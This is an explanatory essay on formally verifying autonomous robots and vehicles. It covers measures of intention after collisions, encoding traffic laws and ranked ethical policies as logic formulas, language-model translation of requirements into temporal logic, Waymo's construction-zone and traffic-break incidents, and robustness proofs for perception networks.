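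The robot's reasoning depends on the accuracy of its simulation. If the simulation wrongly predicts that a door will open into an empty corridor, the robot can hit a patient even though it reasoned correctly from that prediction. The decision program is written in Python, but AJPF works with Java, so Bremner and colleagues wrote software to translate it. The proof therefore applies to the robot only if the translation is faithful.

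The robot also has an "ethical black box", which records the information behind each decision. After an accident, an investigator could use it to find out whether the robot believed somebody was behind the door. The careless and indifferent robots would have different records, even though they opened the same door.

### Measuring intention after a collision

Many robots have no list of beliefs to record. *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to investigate such a robot after it has caused harm. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues think manufacturers of robots that harm people intentionally should face stricter standards than manufacturers of negligent ones, so whether a robot caused harm intentionally could matter in court.

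Their method needs a model of the surroundings with probabilities, and the robot's policy. For each state, a model checker calculates three probabilities that the harmful event will happen: P for the actual policy, Pmax for the policy most likely to cause the event, and Pmin for the policy least likely to. Two numbers follow from these:

- The *scope of agency* is Pmax − Pmin, which measures how much influence the robot had.
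- The *intention quotient* is (P − Pmin) / (Pmax − Pmin), which measures how close the robot came to the policy most likely to cause the event.

Suppose a car could have limited the chance of hitting a pedestrian to 10%, or raised it to 60% by aiming at her. If its actual driving gave a 50% chance, its scope of agency was 0.5 and its intention quotient was 0.8.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues average the scope of agency over a whole run. They also average the quotient, giving more weight to moments when the robot had more influence. In their example, they require an average scope of at least 0.5. An average quotient of 0.75 or more then counts as evidence of intention, and 0.25 or less counts as evidence against it. A court might choose different thresholds.

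In that example, a car hits a pedestrian on a crossing where the road is slippery and a parked truck blocks the view. The model has about 120,000 states. Along the actual run, the quotient was 0.73, but the scope of agency was only 0.18 because by then the car could do little to change the result. The run therefore didn't support a conclusion.

The software then generated similar scenarios, varying how slippery the road was, how cautious the pedestrian was and whether the truck was there. With 21 scenarios, including the original, the average scope reached 0.50 and the quotient 0.84. This took a little over five minutes on an ordinary computer. They also compared three driving programs in the same situation:

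| Driving program | Scenarios | Intention quotient | Scope of agency | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.86 | 0.52 | evidence of intention |
| 2 | 100 | 0.53 | 0.64 | no conclusion |
| 3 | 26 | 0.14 | 0.50 | evidence against intention |

The method clearly separates programs 1 and 3, but it is less clear that it measures intention. When a patient stands behind the door, the careless and hostile robots both choose the action most likely to hit her, so both have a quotient of 1. They differ when nobody is there, because the hostile robot waits for somebody to arrive and the careless robot opens the door at once. An examiner therefore has to include moments when nobody is there. These are easier to leave out when scenarios are generated automatically, because the formulas keep only scenarios that end in the harmful event.

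A high quotient is therefore good evidence that a robot was dangerous, but weaker evidence that it intended harm. Cano Córdoba and colleagues describe the evidence as incomplete, partly because the method doesn't reveal what the robot believed. Their example also counts some near misses as collisions, because its collision states include some where the car and the pedestrian are several metres apart.

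*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) extends both measures from reaching a set of states to satisfying any logical formula. An examiner could then ask whether a robot was trying to keep one ward waiting longer than the others, a pattern that no single state would show.

### Missing beliefs and renamed goals

A robot can pass a check that it never intends harm simply because it doesn't believe its actions will cause any. For example, a careless robot that never believes opening a door will hit someone can open the door without intending anything it believes to be harmful. A manufacturer could exploit this by leaving out the sensor that would detect people behind the door.

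Part of the problem is how engineers write the formula. Dennis and colleagues require the robot always to believe that nothing bad is happening. This is stronger than requiring it never to believe that something bad is happening, which a robot with no beliefs at all would satisfy. The stronger requirement ensures that the robot has a belief about the matter, although that belief may be wrong.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner address a similar problem in defining blame. If a doctor prescribes a drug without reading its warnings and a patient dies, they judge the doctor by the beliefs he should have had. The hospital can hold the robot to a similar standard using AJPF, whose formulas can refer to sensor reports as well as beliefs. It can require that whenever the sensor reports somebody behind the door, the robot believes somebody is there before choosing an action. The careless robot fails this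 check, but the check does not cover whether the sensor's report is correct, which is a separate question about perception.

Another objection is that a goal's name may not match the behaviour it produces. AJPF looks up goals by name. If a programmer renames "hit a patient" as "goal 17", a check for "hit a patient" no longer detects the goal, but the robot behaves as before. A programmer can also create a mismatch by accident, by writing a plan for "greet visitor" that makes the robot roll into people.

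Engineers can test whether a goal does what its name suggests. For example, AJPF can check that a robot drops the goal "deliver medicine" once it believes that the medicine has arrived, as it should. The rule about doors is more robust because it compares only readings and actions, so the names of the goals don't affect it. It is sensible to use both kinds of check, since the structural one can detect the indifferent robot and the counterfactual one can detect a hostile robot with misleading labels.

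### Robots without a list of goals

A learned controller, such as a neural network that turns camera images into movements, usually has no list of beliefs, goals and plans that AJPF could inspect. Adding a BDI program above it helps only in part, because proving that the program intends to open the door gently doesn't prove anything about how the network moves the arm.

The behavioural tests still apply to a learned controller, as the CoinRun example shows. Cano Córdoba and colleagues' method is harder to use, because someone first has to translate the network into a policy for the relevant part of the model. They suggest that software might infer a policy from a record of the robot's actions, but the inference would have to be accurate before anyone relied on it for accountability.

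Like other tests, a behavioural test can reveal a bad intention but can't rule one out. The robot may be hostile towards one patient who wasn't in any of the situations tested.

The hospital can guard against this particular danger without knowing the robot's intentions. A monitor that keeps a door shut whenever the sensor reports somebody behind it stops the careless, indifferent and hostile robots alike. Intentions still matter when the hospital decides what else to guard against, because the careless robot needs its program corrected, whereas the hostile one may try to harm patients elsewhere, such as on the stairs.

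## Writing laws, ethical rules and instructions as formulas

Every proof about a robot starts from a formula that somebody has to write. If the formula differs from the intended rule, the proof is still valid, but it doesn't show that the robot follows the intended rule.

Suppose the hospital doesn't want its robot to wake patients unnecessarily. An engineer writes G(asleep → ¬enter), which means that the robot never enters a room where the patient is asleep. A model checker can prove this for every run, but the robot then won't bring a sleeping patient a heart drug due at three in the morning. The engineer could add an exception for urgent deliveries, but would then have to list which deliveries are urgent. People on the ward can judge what counts as "unnecessarily" in each case, but an engineer writing a formula has to decide in advance.

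### Overtaking on the right

Traffic law should be easier, because legislators have already written the rules down. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic forbids overtaking on the right in countries that drive on the right, except in congested traffic. *From Specifications to Behavior* (Esterle, Aravantinos and Knoll, 2019) translates this rule into linear temporal logic so that a driverless car could check its plans against it.

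They first had to choose which facts a formula can mention. In their model, a car is behind another vehicle, to its left, to its right or in front of it. A plan for the next four seconds becomes a sequence of these positions. In the notation used for the hospital robot, the formula is

¬congested → G ¬(behind ∧ X(behind U (right U front))).

The part after G ¬ describes overtaking on the right. The car starts behind the other vehicle, may stay there for a while, then moves along its right side and ends up in front. Each stage can last any number of steps, so the formula also covers slow overtaking. Esterle and colleagues tried it on made-up sequences, including these:

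| Positions relative to the other vehicle | Result |
|---|---|
| behind, behind, left, front | allowed |
| behind, behind, right, behind | allowed |
| right, right, front, front | allowed |
| behind, right, right, front | forbidden |
| behind, right, right, behind, right, front | forbidden |

A car that is already on the right may drive past, because the forbidden sequence has to begin behind the other vehicle. This is sensible, but it creates a loophole because a driverless car makes a new plan every few moments. One plan can take it from behind the other vehicle to the right, and the next can take it past, so two legal plans together make up the forbidden manoeuvre. Esterle and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest including the car's past positions in the check.

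The model leaves out speed, so the formula relies on another part of the car's software to report congestion. That software could, for example, report it when all other vehicles are slower than a certain threshold, which somebody still has to choose.

Because "¬congested" stands outside G, it is checked only at the first step. If a plan begins in a traffic jam, the car may therefore overtake on the right even after the jam clears. This hardly matters over four seconds, but a monitor that applied the same formula to a whole journey would suspend the rule throughout if the car set off in a jam. Moving the condition inside G would fix this, but the engineers would then have to decide what should happen if the jam clears when the car is partway through overtaking.

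Esterle and colleagues used the model checker NuSMV to check plans against this rule and two others. In a simulated scene with one other vehicle and a pedestrian crossing, the car had 139 possible plans when each step lasted a second, and 83 of them obeyed the rules. With half-second steps, it had 75,441 plans. Each check took about 24 milliseconds, so checking every plan for four seconds of driving would take about half an hour. A planner would have to rank the plans first and check only the best ones.

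### What happens to ordinary words

*Specification and Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Bozga and Sifakis, 2021) uses a richer logic, in which formulas can refer to a map and to each vehicle's route, speed and waiting time. The paper prints its formulas next to the official wording of rules for roundabouts and all-way stop junctions. The table shows some choices from this paper and from the work of Esterle and colleagues.

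| Words in the rule | What the formula contains | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| a vehicle that "slows down or waits" at a crossing | a vehicle with a crossing just in front of it | also forbids overtaking a vehicle that isn't slowing down |
| pedestrians who "intend to use" a crossing | the pedestrian's position | someone at the kerb, facing the road while waiting for a friend, counts |
| the driver "can proceed" | the car eventually enters the junction | a permission becomes a duty, with no deadline |
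| "at the same time" | exactly equal waiting times | a car that stops a tenth of a second later counts as later |
| "a gap in traffic" | no vehicle within a certain distance | somebody has to choose the distance |
| "look to your left" | nothing | only the car's movements matter |

Most of these choices are defensible. Replacing a pedestrian's intention with her position, for example, makes the car more cautious. But a lawyer who read only the statement "the car provably obeys the rule on crossings" would not know that anyone had made this choice.

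Right of way is harder to express. If two cars arrive from opposite directions and one of them is turning, the car going straight has priority. Bozga and Sifakis's formula for this rule requires only that the car going straight eventually enters the junction. The turning car can enter first without violating this formula, although doing so might violate their separate formula about safe distances.

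A stronger formula covers two cars that arrive together, one to the right of the other. The car on the left must stay at its entrance until the car on the right is in the junction. If four cars arrive together from four roads, each has another car on its right, so none may enter before that car does. Taken literally, the formulas can all be true only if the four cars enter at the same moment, which would probably cause a crash. Human drivers usually solve this by waving someone through.

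Conflicts like this are hard to find by reading rules one at a time. *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification* (2022) proposes combining formal versions of several traffic rules in one model, so a model checker can search for situations where they conflict.

### "Drive carefully" as a distance

The law also expects drivers to take reasonable care, which no list of positions captures. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS), a set of rules from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, deliberately replaces reasonable care with distances that a car can calculate. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, present RSS as one interpretation of the legal duty of care. They wanted the rules to agree with how people understand the law, without making cars drive so cautiously that they block traffic, and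 they wanted to be able to prove that a car follows them.

RSS is meant to ensure that a car never *causes* an accident. It does not guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car surrounded by other cars can't prevent them from driving into it.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, lists the five informal principles behind the rules, such as "Don't cut in recklessly" and "Right of way is given, not taken". Engineers turn them into a separate mathematical rule for each kind of situation. When one car follows another in the same lane, the distance between them must be more than

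vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − w²/2B,

or more than zero if this number is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and w that of the front car. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least b. The front car can brake at a rate of up to B.

Hasuo quotes sample values of 0.3 seconds for ρ and 2, 4 and 8 metres per second squared for a, b and B. If both cars travel at 25 metres per second (90 kilometres per hour), the rear car covers 7.6 metres before it responds and 81.9 metres while braking. The front car covers 39.1 metres while braking. The required gap is therefore 7.6 + 81.9 − 39.1 = 50.4 metres, close to the 50 metres given by the two-second rule.

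The proof covers the worst case, in which the front car brakes as hard as it can while the rear car accelerates for the whole response time. If the rear car then brakes at rate b, it stops before it reaches the front car. This assumes that the front car never slows down faster than B. Hasuo gives the example of a car hit by a comet as an exception, but a more common one would be a car that runs into a stationary lorry.

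Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision that happens while both cars are still moving, because it only compares the places where they come to rest. Suppose the rear car has the better brakes, with b = 8 and B = 4, and everything else is as before. The formula then requires no gap. But the rear car gains about 0.7 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so it would hit the front car if the gap were smaller than that. Koopman and colleagues extended the formula to cover this case. Hasuo's version of the proof avoids it by assuming that B is greater than b.

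The formula also has no terms for ice, hills, bends or worn tyres, which all affect braking. If the rear car in the original example could brake at only 2 metres per second squared, it would need a gap of about 132 metres. Values chosen for an icy hill would make the car leave much larger gaps than it needs on a dry road, and values chosen for a dry road would be unsafe on ice. Koopman and colleagues propose dividing driving conditions into many narrow sets, each with its own limits and its own proof. The car must then identify which set applies, and it may get this wrong.

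Even with perfect parameter values, keeping a safe following distance is only part of careful driving. A careful driver slows down when a ball rolls into the road, because a child may run after it. RSS covers this case only if someone writes a rule for it.

However, RSS makes it much easier to discuss disagreements precisely than a word like "careful" does. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to help set the values. A regulator can object that a response time of 0.3 seconds is too short, and engineers can calculate the effect of changing it. Raising it to one second, for example, increases the gap from 50 to 78 metres.

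### Ranking ethical principles

Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher, Marija Slavkovik and Matt Webster applied a similar idea to ethics in a 2016 paper. They gave an autonomous system an explicit list of principles, ranked by how serious it is to violate each one. *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* (2024) formally defines an *ethical policy* as a finite set of principles with a total order, which means that for any two principles, either one is more serious to violate or they are equally serious.

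*Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018) describes how the ETHAN system uses the policy. A planner proposes several plans and labels each with the principles it affects. A BDI program uses the policy's ranking to choose among them, preferring plans that violate fewer and less serious principles. It does this only in exceptional circumstances. The designers assume that earlier testing or verification has ensured ethical behaviour in normal operation.

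One case study was a pilotless aircraft that had to consider ethical principles as well as the rules of the air. Suppose its engine fails and it can come down on a busy road, in a field of cows or in a lake, where it would be destroyed. If the policy ranks harm to people as the most serious violation, followed by harm to animals and then damage to property, the aircraft chooses the lake.

*Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015), by Dennis and her co-authors, uses model checking to prove that the agent program never carries out a plan it knows to be unethical if it has an ethical one. It also proves that if every plan violates some principle, the program chooses the least unethical.

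One objection is that the ranking contains all the ethics, and nobody has verified it. If an engineer put property at the top and people at the bottom, the aircraft would land on the busy road, and the same kind of proof would show that it had chosen the "least unethical" plan. *Formal Raising* (2026) therefore describes the result as a proof that the agent selects the most ethical plan "according to a specified policy".

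The ranking can also be too crude. If harm to people always outranks damage to property, the aircraft would destroy a hospital's power supply rather than bruise someone. Designers could split "harm to people" into several principles of different seriousness, but they would have to decide which harms belong under each principle.

An advantage of this method is that the ranking is explicit. A hospital's ethics committee can read a list of ten principles, notice that two are in the wrong order and demand a change. The proof then ensures that the program follows the list the committee agreed on. The committee could not read and correct a neural network's priorities this way, because they are spread over millions of numbers. But the advantage depends on somebody reading the list and having the power to change it.

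People can also judge the policy by its results. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) describes a test that a system passes if its choices are sufficiently similar to those of an ethicist. Someone still has to choose the ethicist and the cases, and decide how similar the choices must be.

### The semantic gap

In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) use the term *semantic gap* for the difference between what people intend a system to do and what its specification requires. Any complex product can have one, but they argue that it is wider for autonomous systems because the surroundings are too varied and changeable to describe completely, and the systems are complicated and may change as they learn. Autonomous systems also make decisions that used to depend on human judgement, such as what counts as lawful or considerate behaviour.

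A human driver can cope with gaps in the traffic rules, for example when four cars arrive at a junction together. A highly automated car in a city has no human driver ready to take over. Burton and colleagues point out that its specification must therefore cover every situation, including those in which the car can't reach a completely safe state.

Machine learning lets a system learn from examples what engineers can't put into words, but the engineers then have the difficult task of showing that what it learned matches what they intended.

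A more reliable way to narrow the gap is to simplify the machine's task. Some manufacturers limit automated driving to certain stretches of motorway in good weather, and forbid overtaking. These cars don't need a formula for overtaking on the right, but they are also less useful, as Burton and colleagues acknowledge.

### Checking the formula

No proof can show that a formula matches an unwritten intention, but one way to find mistakes is to test the formula on examples, as Esterle and colleagues did. This works best if the examples come from people who know the rule but not the logic. A traffic lawyer can mark the illegal sequences among twenty short sequences of positions without reading a formula. If the formula's result differs from the lawyer's for any sequence, either the formula is wrong or the lawyer and the engineer have understood the rule differently.

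Recorded behaviour is another source of examples. Bozga and Sifakis mention earlier research that evaluated formal traffic rules on recordings of human drivers. If nearly all drivers at a particular junction violate a formula, the drivers may be at fault, but the formula is worth checking first.

A *vacuity check* detects "if … then" formulas that are true only because their first part never is. In the first model of the Care-O-bot's house, the doorbell never rang, so the formula "if the doorbell rings, the robot eventually answers it" would have been true of any robot. An engineer can check for this by replacing the second part with a claim that should be false, such as "the robot eventually drives into the door". If the model satisfies the new formula too, the proof of the original does not depend on what the robot does when the bell rings.

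These checks can find errors only in rules that somebody has written, so they would not have revealed the hospital's problem with the emergency bed. Burton and colleagues list systematic reviews of the requirements and field tests among the usual ways to confirm that a specification meets users' needs, and a nurse involved in either would probably have asked about the bed.

### Translation by language models

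Writing temporal logic takes training that most nurses and traffic lawyers don't have, so researchers have tried to get language models to do it. The models now rarely get the notation wrong, but a well-formed formula can still have the wrong meaning. *LTLGuard* (2026) reports that Mistral-7B, a small model, produced valid formulas 93% of the time with the help of additional software, but only 39% had the right meaning.

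Exceptions are a common source of errors. Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, gave six larger models 15 requirements from real software projects and asked for five translations of each. One requirement allowed a manual override except under two special conditions. The models translated it correctly in only 17% of attempts. In a typical wrong answer, the formula permitted the override when neither condition applied but did not forbid it when one of them did. A system could therefore allow the override under one of those conditions and still satisfy the formula.

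The models also left out parts of rules. This was the most common type of error in the study, with 32 cases. For example, another requirement said that the person who started a call could talk and everyone else could only listen. Many translations covered the speaker or the listeners but not both.

Legal language causes further problems. In *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (2026), Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues used GPT-4.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, to translate legal rules into Prolog, a logic programming language. They tested it on 20 rules that German courts had derived from the law on solid white lines. The model did best when it had to identify who must do what and describe the traffic scene before writing any code. Even then, it failed on a rule that forbids drivers to start overtaking if the lane is too narrow to do so without crossing the line, losing the connection between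 the narrow lane and the ban.

When a rule mentioned a safe distance, the model typically wrote a condition called "safe distance" and gave no number. This may be the best translation available, because the number is not in the text and a regulator has to supply it, as with the response time in RSS. The translations also did not consistently specify which rule takes precedence in a conflict. For example, one court rule forbids cargo from sticking out over the centre line, while another allows it if traffic on the right would otherwise be in danger and oncoming traffic would not. A program that contains both rules must encode the second as an exception to the first.

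Longer and more deeply nested formulas are harder to get right. *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation* (Bayat, Ozay and colleagues, 2026) measured this with 5,900 pairs of sentences and formulas. It also tested instructions for a robot that moves between coloured regions, and its best model translated fewer than half of them correctly. Translation was the weak point in this system, because the software could almost always build a controller from a correct translation, and every controller it built satisfied the formula.

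Newer models do better. *Efficient Natural Language to Temporal Logic Translation for Real-Time Physical AI* (Schön, Banse and colleagues, 2026) tests Claude Opus 5.5 on three sets of instructions, one of which uses Bayat and colleagues' coloured regions. The table compares results from these studies, but the tasks differ too much to rank the models.

| Study | Material | Model | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
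| Zin and colleagues | 20 court rules on white lines | GPT-4.1 | 55–75%, depending on the method |
| Newcomb and Ochoa | 15 software requirements | six models | 63–83% at the first attempt |
| Bayat and colleagues | sentences generated from formulas | Claude Opus 4.7 | 69% |
| Bayat and colleagues | coloured regions | Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% |
| Schön and colleagues | coloured regions | Claude Opus 5.5 | 74% |
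| Schön and colleagues | places and objects not known in advance | Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% |
| Schön and colleagues | commands for a mine rover | Claude Opus 5.5 | 97% |

The mine rover had the highest score and the most restricted commands. Each command combined at most three requirements. These came from eleven types and could refer only to 36 facts that the designers had fixed in advance. Schön and colleagues also built a much smaller translator that only answers set questions about a command, such as whether it names a place to avoid. It translated 95% of the rover's commands correctly and ran on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Limiting what users can ask for may therefore help as much as using a larger model.

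Even at 97% accuracy, about one command in 36 is translated incorrectly. One of the rover's commands is to fetch an explosive charge, blast a vein of rock and leave the blast zone within 60 seconds. If the translation omits the last step, a controller can satisfy the formula and leave the rover next to the explosion.

Asking the user can catch some of these errors. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), one earlier method reached 86% accuracy when people helped resolve ambiguities, compared with 44% when they didn't. Bayat and colleagues' software translates each formula back into English and builds a controller only after the user confirms the translation. It translates using fixed grammatical rules, so a language model can't repeat its misunderstanding at this step. The sentences can be clumsy, though, and a busy nurse may approve one without noticing a missing exception.

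All the accuracy figures depend on people who already knew the correct translation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* points out that a new kind of task has no standard independent of the specification under evaluation. If a hospital invents a rule for its own wards, nobody has a correct formula to compare with the model's answer, so the hospital has to ask the people who wanted the rule what they meant.

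## When perception and learned control decide what a situation means

On 6 November 2026, highway patrol officers in San Francisco were holding back freeway traffic to clear debris when a driverless Waymo taxi tried to pass them. The car edged towards an opening near the patrol cars, paused, and fell back into line after officers closed the gap, according to Potter in *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*. The day before, three Waymo cars had driven into a construction closure on US Route 101, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

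On 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV called the cars' freeway driving an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering construction zones where people were working. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had involved no injuries or collisions. It also suspended driverless freeway trips in its other markets but kept its cars running on city streets.

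A car can avoid every obstacle in a closed lane and still be wrong to drive there. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo's recall documents list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision.

### Recognising an order

In a traffic break, a patrol car with its lights on weaves slowly across the lanes. This works because drivers understand it and stay behind the car even if there is room to pass. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan remembers that his first traffic break confused him, but he slowed down anyway because an officer swerving with flashing lights probably didn't want him to speed up.

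Cones also work by convention. The gaps in a row of cones can be wide enough for a car, so a program that treats cones only as objects to avoid may drive between them. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars drove between the cones that closed a lane near San Francisco. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a recall notice filed with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, Waymo attributes such incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both.

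Waymo changed the software's priorities, improved its recognition of construction zones, and made cars slow down when they detect that they may be in one. By 29 June, every car capable of driverless operation had the update, but more cars entered closed lanes in the autumn.

Even when a car recognises an order, another rule can override it. In 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on before the lights went off. Waymo had designed its cars not to get in the way of buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the company explains that the software sometimes treated the waiting car as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and so as needing to move. Waymo changed the software to prioritise staying stopped for the bus. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic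 Control* (2026), regulators are investigating whether that change worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had deployed it.

An order can also still apply after the signal that conveyed it ends. A traffic officer's last instruction may apply even when a van hides the officer, whereas the road is clear once an obstacle disappears. In one collision, a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions at an intersection before something temporarily hid the officer from view. Waymo updated its software to respond better to people directing traffic.

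The meaning of a gesture also depends on the authority of the person making it. Hogan asks what a car should do if somebody who isn't a police officer waves it through a red light. The gesture may look exactly like an officer's, so recognising the arm movement is not enough.

### A proof about a signal

The hospital robot has the same problem on a smaller scale. People read the P in G(P → ¬move) as "a person is ahead", but in the program P is a variable that the perception software sets. To conclude that the robot never moves while a person is actually ahead, the hospital needs two claims:

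- Whenever a person is ahead, the perception software sets P to true.
- Whenever P is true, the robot does not move.

A model checker can prove the second claim from the robot's decision rules, but the first depends on patients, lighting, cameras and all the ways a person can appear, including as a shape under a blanket. The proof doesn't depend on what P means, so renaming P "signal 1" would leave it unchanged.

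A change in perception can also make an old proof about decisions irrelevant. Waymo's software already had features for keeping out of the way of buses, but the school-bus fault appeared only after a release in August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. Suppose engineers had earlier proved that the car always waits for a school bus, assuming that the software never classifies the car as blocking a bus it has stopped for. The new prediction method would have broken that assumption without changing any decision rules.

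### Does the world still fit the model?

A monitor can check assumptions of this kind while the robot runs, as in the cruise control example. Ferrando and colleagues write the assumptions as *trace expressions*, which describe which sequences of events may occur. The monitor starts with the full expression. After each event, it raises an error if the event was not allowed. Otherwise, it replaces the expression with one that describes what may happen next.

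This notation can express patterns that linear temporal logic cannot, including some that require unlimited counting. For example, a hospital could assume that the number of people who leave an initially empty room never exceeds the number who have entered. If the door sensor reports that two people went in and three came out, either the sensor is wrong or the room has another door.

If such an error appears during testing, engineers should revise the assumption, repeat the proof and test again. Once the robot is in service, an error should instead trigger a handover to a person, a fail-safe, or new reasoning about whether the robot is still safe.

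A more basic limitation is that the monitor can't check whether the robot's beliefs match its surroundings. In Ferrando and colleagues' system, an *abstraction engine* turns sensor data into beliefs such as "safe to accelerate", and the monitor observes when the engine adds or removes a belief. It could detect a car that believes both that it must wait for a bus and that it is blocking the bus, if the model rules out that combination. But if the perception software misses a patient on the floor, the monitor receives the same signals as for an empty corridor, which is normal, so it reports no error.

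A second sensor could help. If the model requires the camera and a laser scanner to agree about obstacles, the monitor can report a disagreement. It can detect reports that contradict each other or the model, but not false reports that are consistent with both, such as when the two sensors miss the same patient.

### What can be proved about a neural network

Perception software usually relies on neural networks, and people can prove some things about these too. The most common result is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the output. Let x be an image made up of pixel values xᵢ, and let f(x) be the network's answer. The network is robust at x, up to a change of ε, if

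|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i implies f(x′) = f(x).

A toy network with two pixels shows how such a proof can work. The brightness of each pixel is between 0 and 1. The network calculates

h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1), score = 2h₁ − h₂

and reports a person if the score is above zero. For x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the score is 0.9.

Now let each pixel change by up to 0.1. Then h₁ is at least 0.3 and h₂ is at most 0.3, so the score is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.3. The network therefore still reports a person for all of the infinitely many inputs in this range.

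If the pixels may change by up to 0.2, the same method gives a lower limit of −0.3, so it can't confirm that the network is robust. The network is still robust, because the score never falls below 0.1. The limit is too low because the method combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which need different values of x₁ and can't occur together. Like the analysers that look for crashes, the method loses a connection between two quantities and raises a false alarm. More precise methods keep such connections but need more computing.

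A robust network can still be wrong. For example, a network that outputs "no person" for every image is perfectly robust. To get a more useful result, somebody has to label an image, such as by confirming that it contains a pedestrian. A robustness proof then extends the correct answer for that image to all the images that differ slightly from it.

The extended set is enormous but contains little variety. If a pedestrian in a black coat moves slightly to the left in front of a white wall, some pixels change from white to black. Those pixels change by far more than 0.1, so the proof doesn't cover her new position, let alone another pedestrian.

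In their 2022 paper "(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!", Nicholas Carlini and colleagues certified that a large image classifier's answer was correct for 71% of the test images and would stay the same under any change of size up to 0.5. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values. If every value in an image of 224 by 224 pixels changed equally, each could change by only about 0.0013, a third of the smallest step in an ordinary image file. Even this guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method relies on classifying many copies of an image with random noise added.

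To prove that the network "recognises pedestrians", we would need a formula that is true of exactly those images that contain a pedestrian. Nobody has such a formula, and engineers train networks on examples because they can't write one. It would have to cover a child in a dinosaur costume and a man carrying a mattress but exclude a poster of either.

Proofs about networks are more informative when the inputs have a clear meaning. In their 2017 paper on the tool Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues verified properties of networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions. These networks receive five numbers, including the distance and direction of the other aircraft. One proof showed that one of the networks advises a strong right turn if the other aircraft is near and approaching from the left. "Near" and "from the left" are ranges of the inputs. The proof relies on whatever measured those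 inputs, just as the hospital's proof relies on P.

### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Engineers can avoid defining "pedestrian" or "runway" in pixels by stating the requirement for the whole system, as Sanjit Seshia, Dorsa Sadigh and Shankar Sastry recommend in "Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence". For an automatic braking system, for example, engineers can require the car to keep a minimum distance from whatever is ahead. A misclassified image then matters only if it can lead the car to get too close. Engineers still need a model of how situations in the world produce images.

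Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso, Christopher Strong and Mykel Kochenderfer built such a model for a taxiing aircraft in their 2021 paper "Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models". A camera on the wing films the runway. From each picture, a network estimates p, the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and θ, its heading relative to the line in degrees. The controller then sets the steering angle to

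−0.74p − 0.44θ.

If the aircraft is 5 metres to one side and pointing straight ahead, it steers 3.7 degrees back towards the centre. If the network's position estimate is off by a metre, the steering changes by 0.74 degrees, and the controller has a chance to correct this using later pictures.

The pictures have 128 pixels after processing, and most combinations of 128 brightness values don't look like a runway. The researchers therefore trained a second network, called a generator, to produce realistic pictures from four numbers. Two are the aircraft's position and heading, and the other two account for the remaining differences between pictures. The proof then works as follows:

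1. Connect the generator to the network that estimates the position, so that the combined network has four inputs instead of 128.
2. Divide all possible positions and headings into small cells.
3. For each cell, calculate a range that contains every steering command the combined network could produce there.
4. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could reach next, and repeat.

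They proved that the controller keeps the aircraft on the runway and guides it towards the centre, provided that the camera's pictures are among those the generator can produce. They estimated, rather than proved, how well the generator covers real pictures by checking how many pictures from a data set had a close match among the generated ones. The data set came from a flight simulator, so the estimate is little evidence of coverage for a wet runway at sunset unless the data include one.

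### Error rates

Another approach is to include perception errors in the model. Corina Păsăreanu and colleagues did this for a taxiing aircraft in "Closed-Loop Analysis of Vision-Based Autonomous Systems" (2023). They used labelled images to count how often the perception network output each position for each true position. They then replaced the camera and network with the resulting table of probabilities, which a model checker could use to calculate the probability that the aircraft would leave the taxiway.

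These probabilities are estimates, so the researchers also calculated ranges for them. Suppose the hospital robot's detector misses 30 out of 3,000 people. Its measured error rate is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is roughly 0.7% to 1.4%.

It also matters whether errors occur independently. Suppose the robot has five passes to detect a person before it is too late to brake, and each pass has a 1% chance of a miss. If the misses are independent, the chance of five in a row is one in ten billion. But if the detector misses her because she is lying under a grey blanket on a grey floor, it will probably miss her every time. If all misses are of this kind, the chance of five in a row is one in a hundred. The model checker's calculation would be correct under either assumption, so the hospital needs evidence about how misses cluster.

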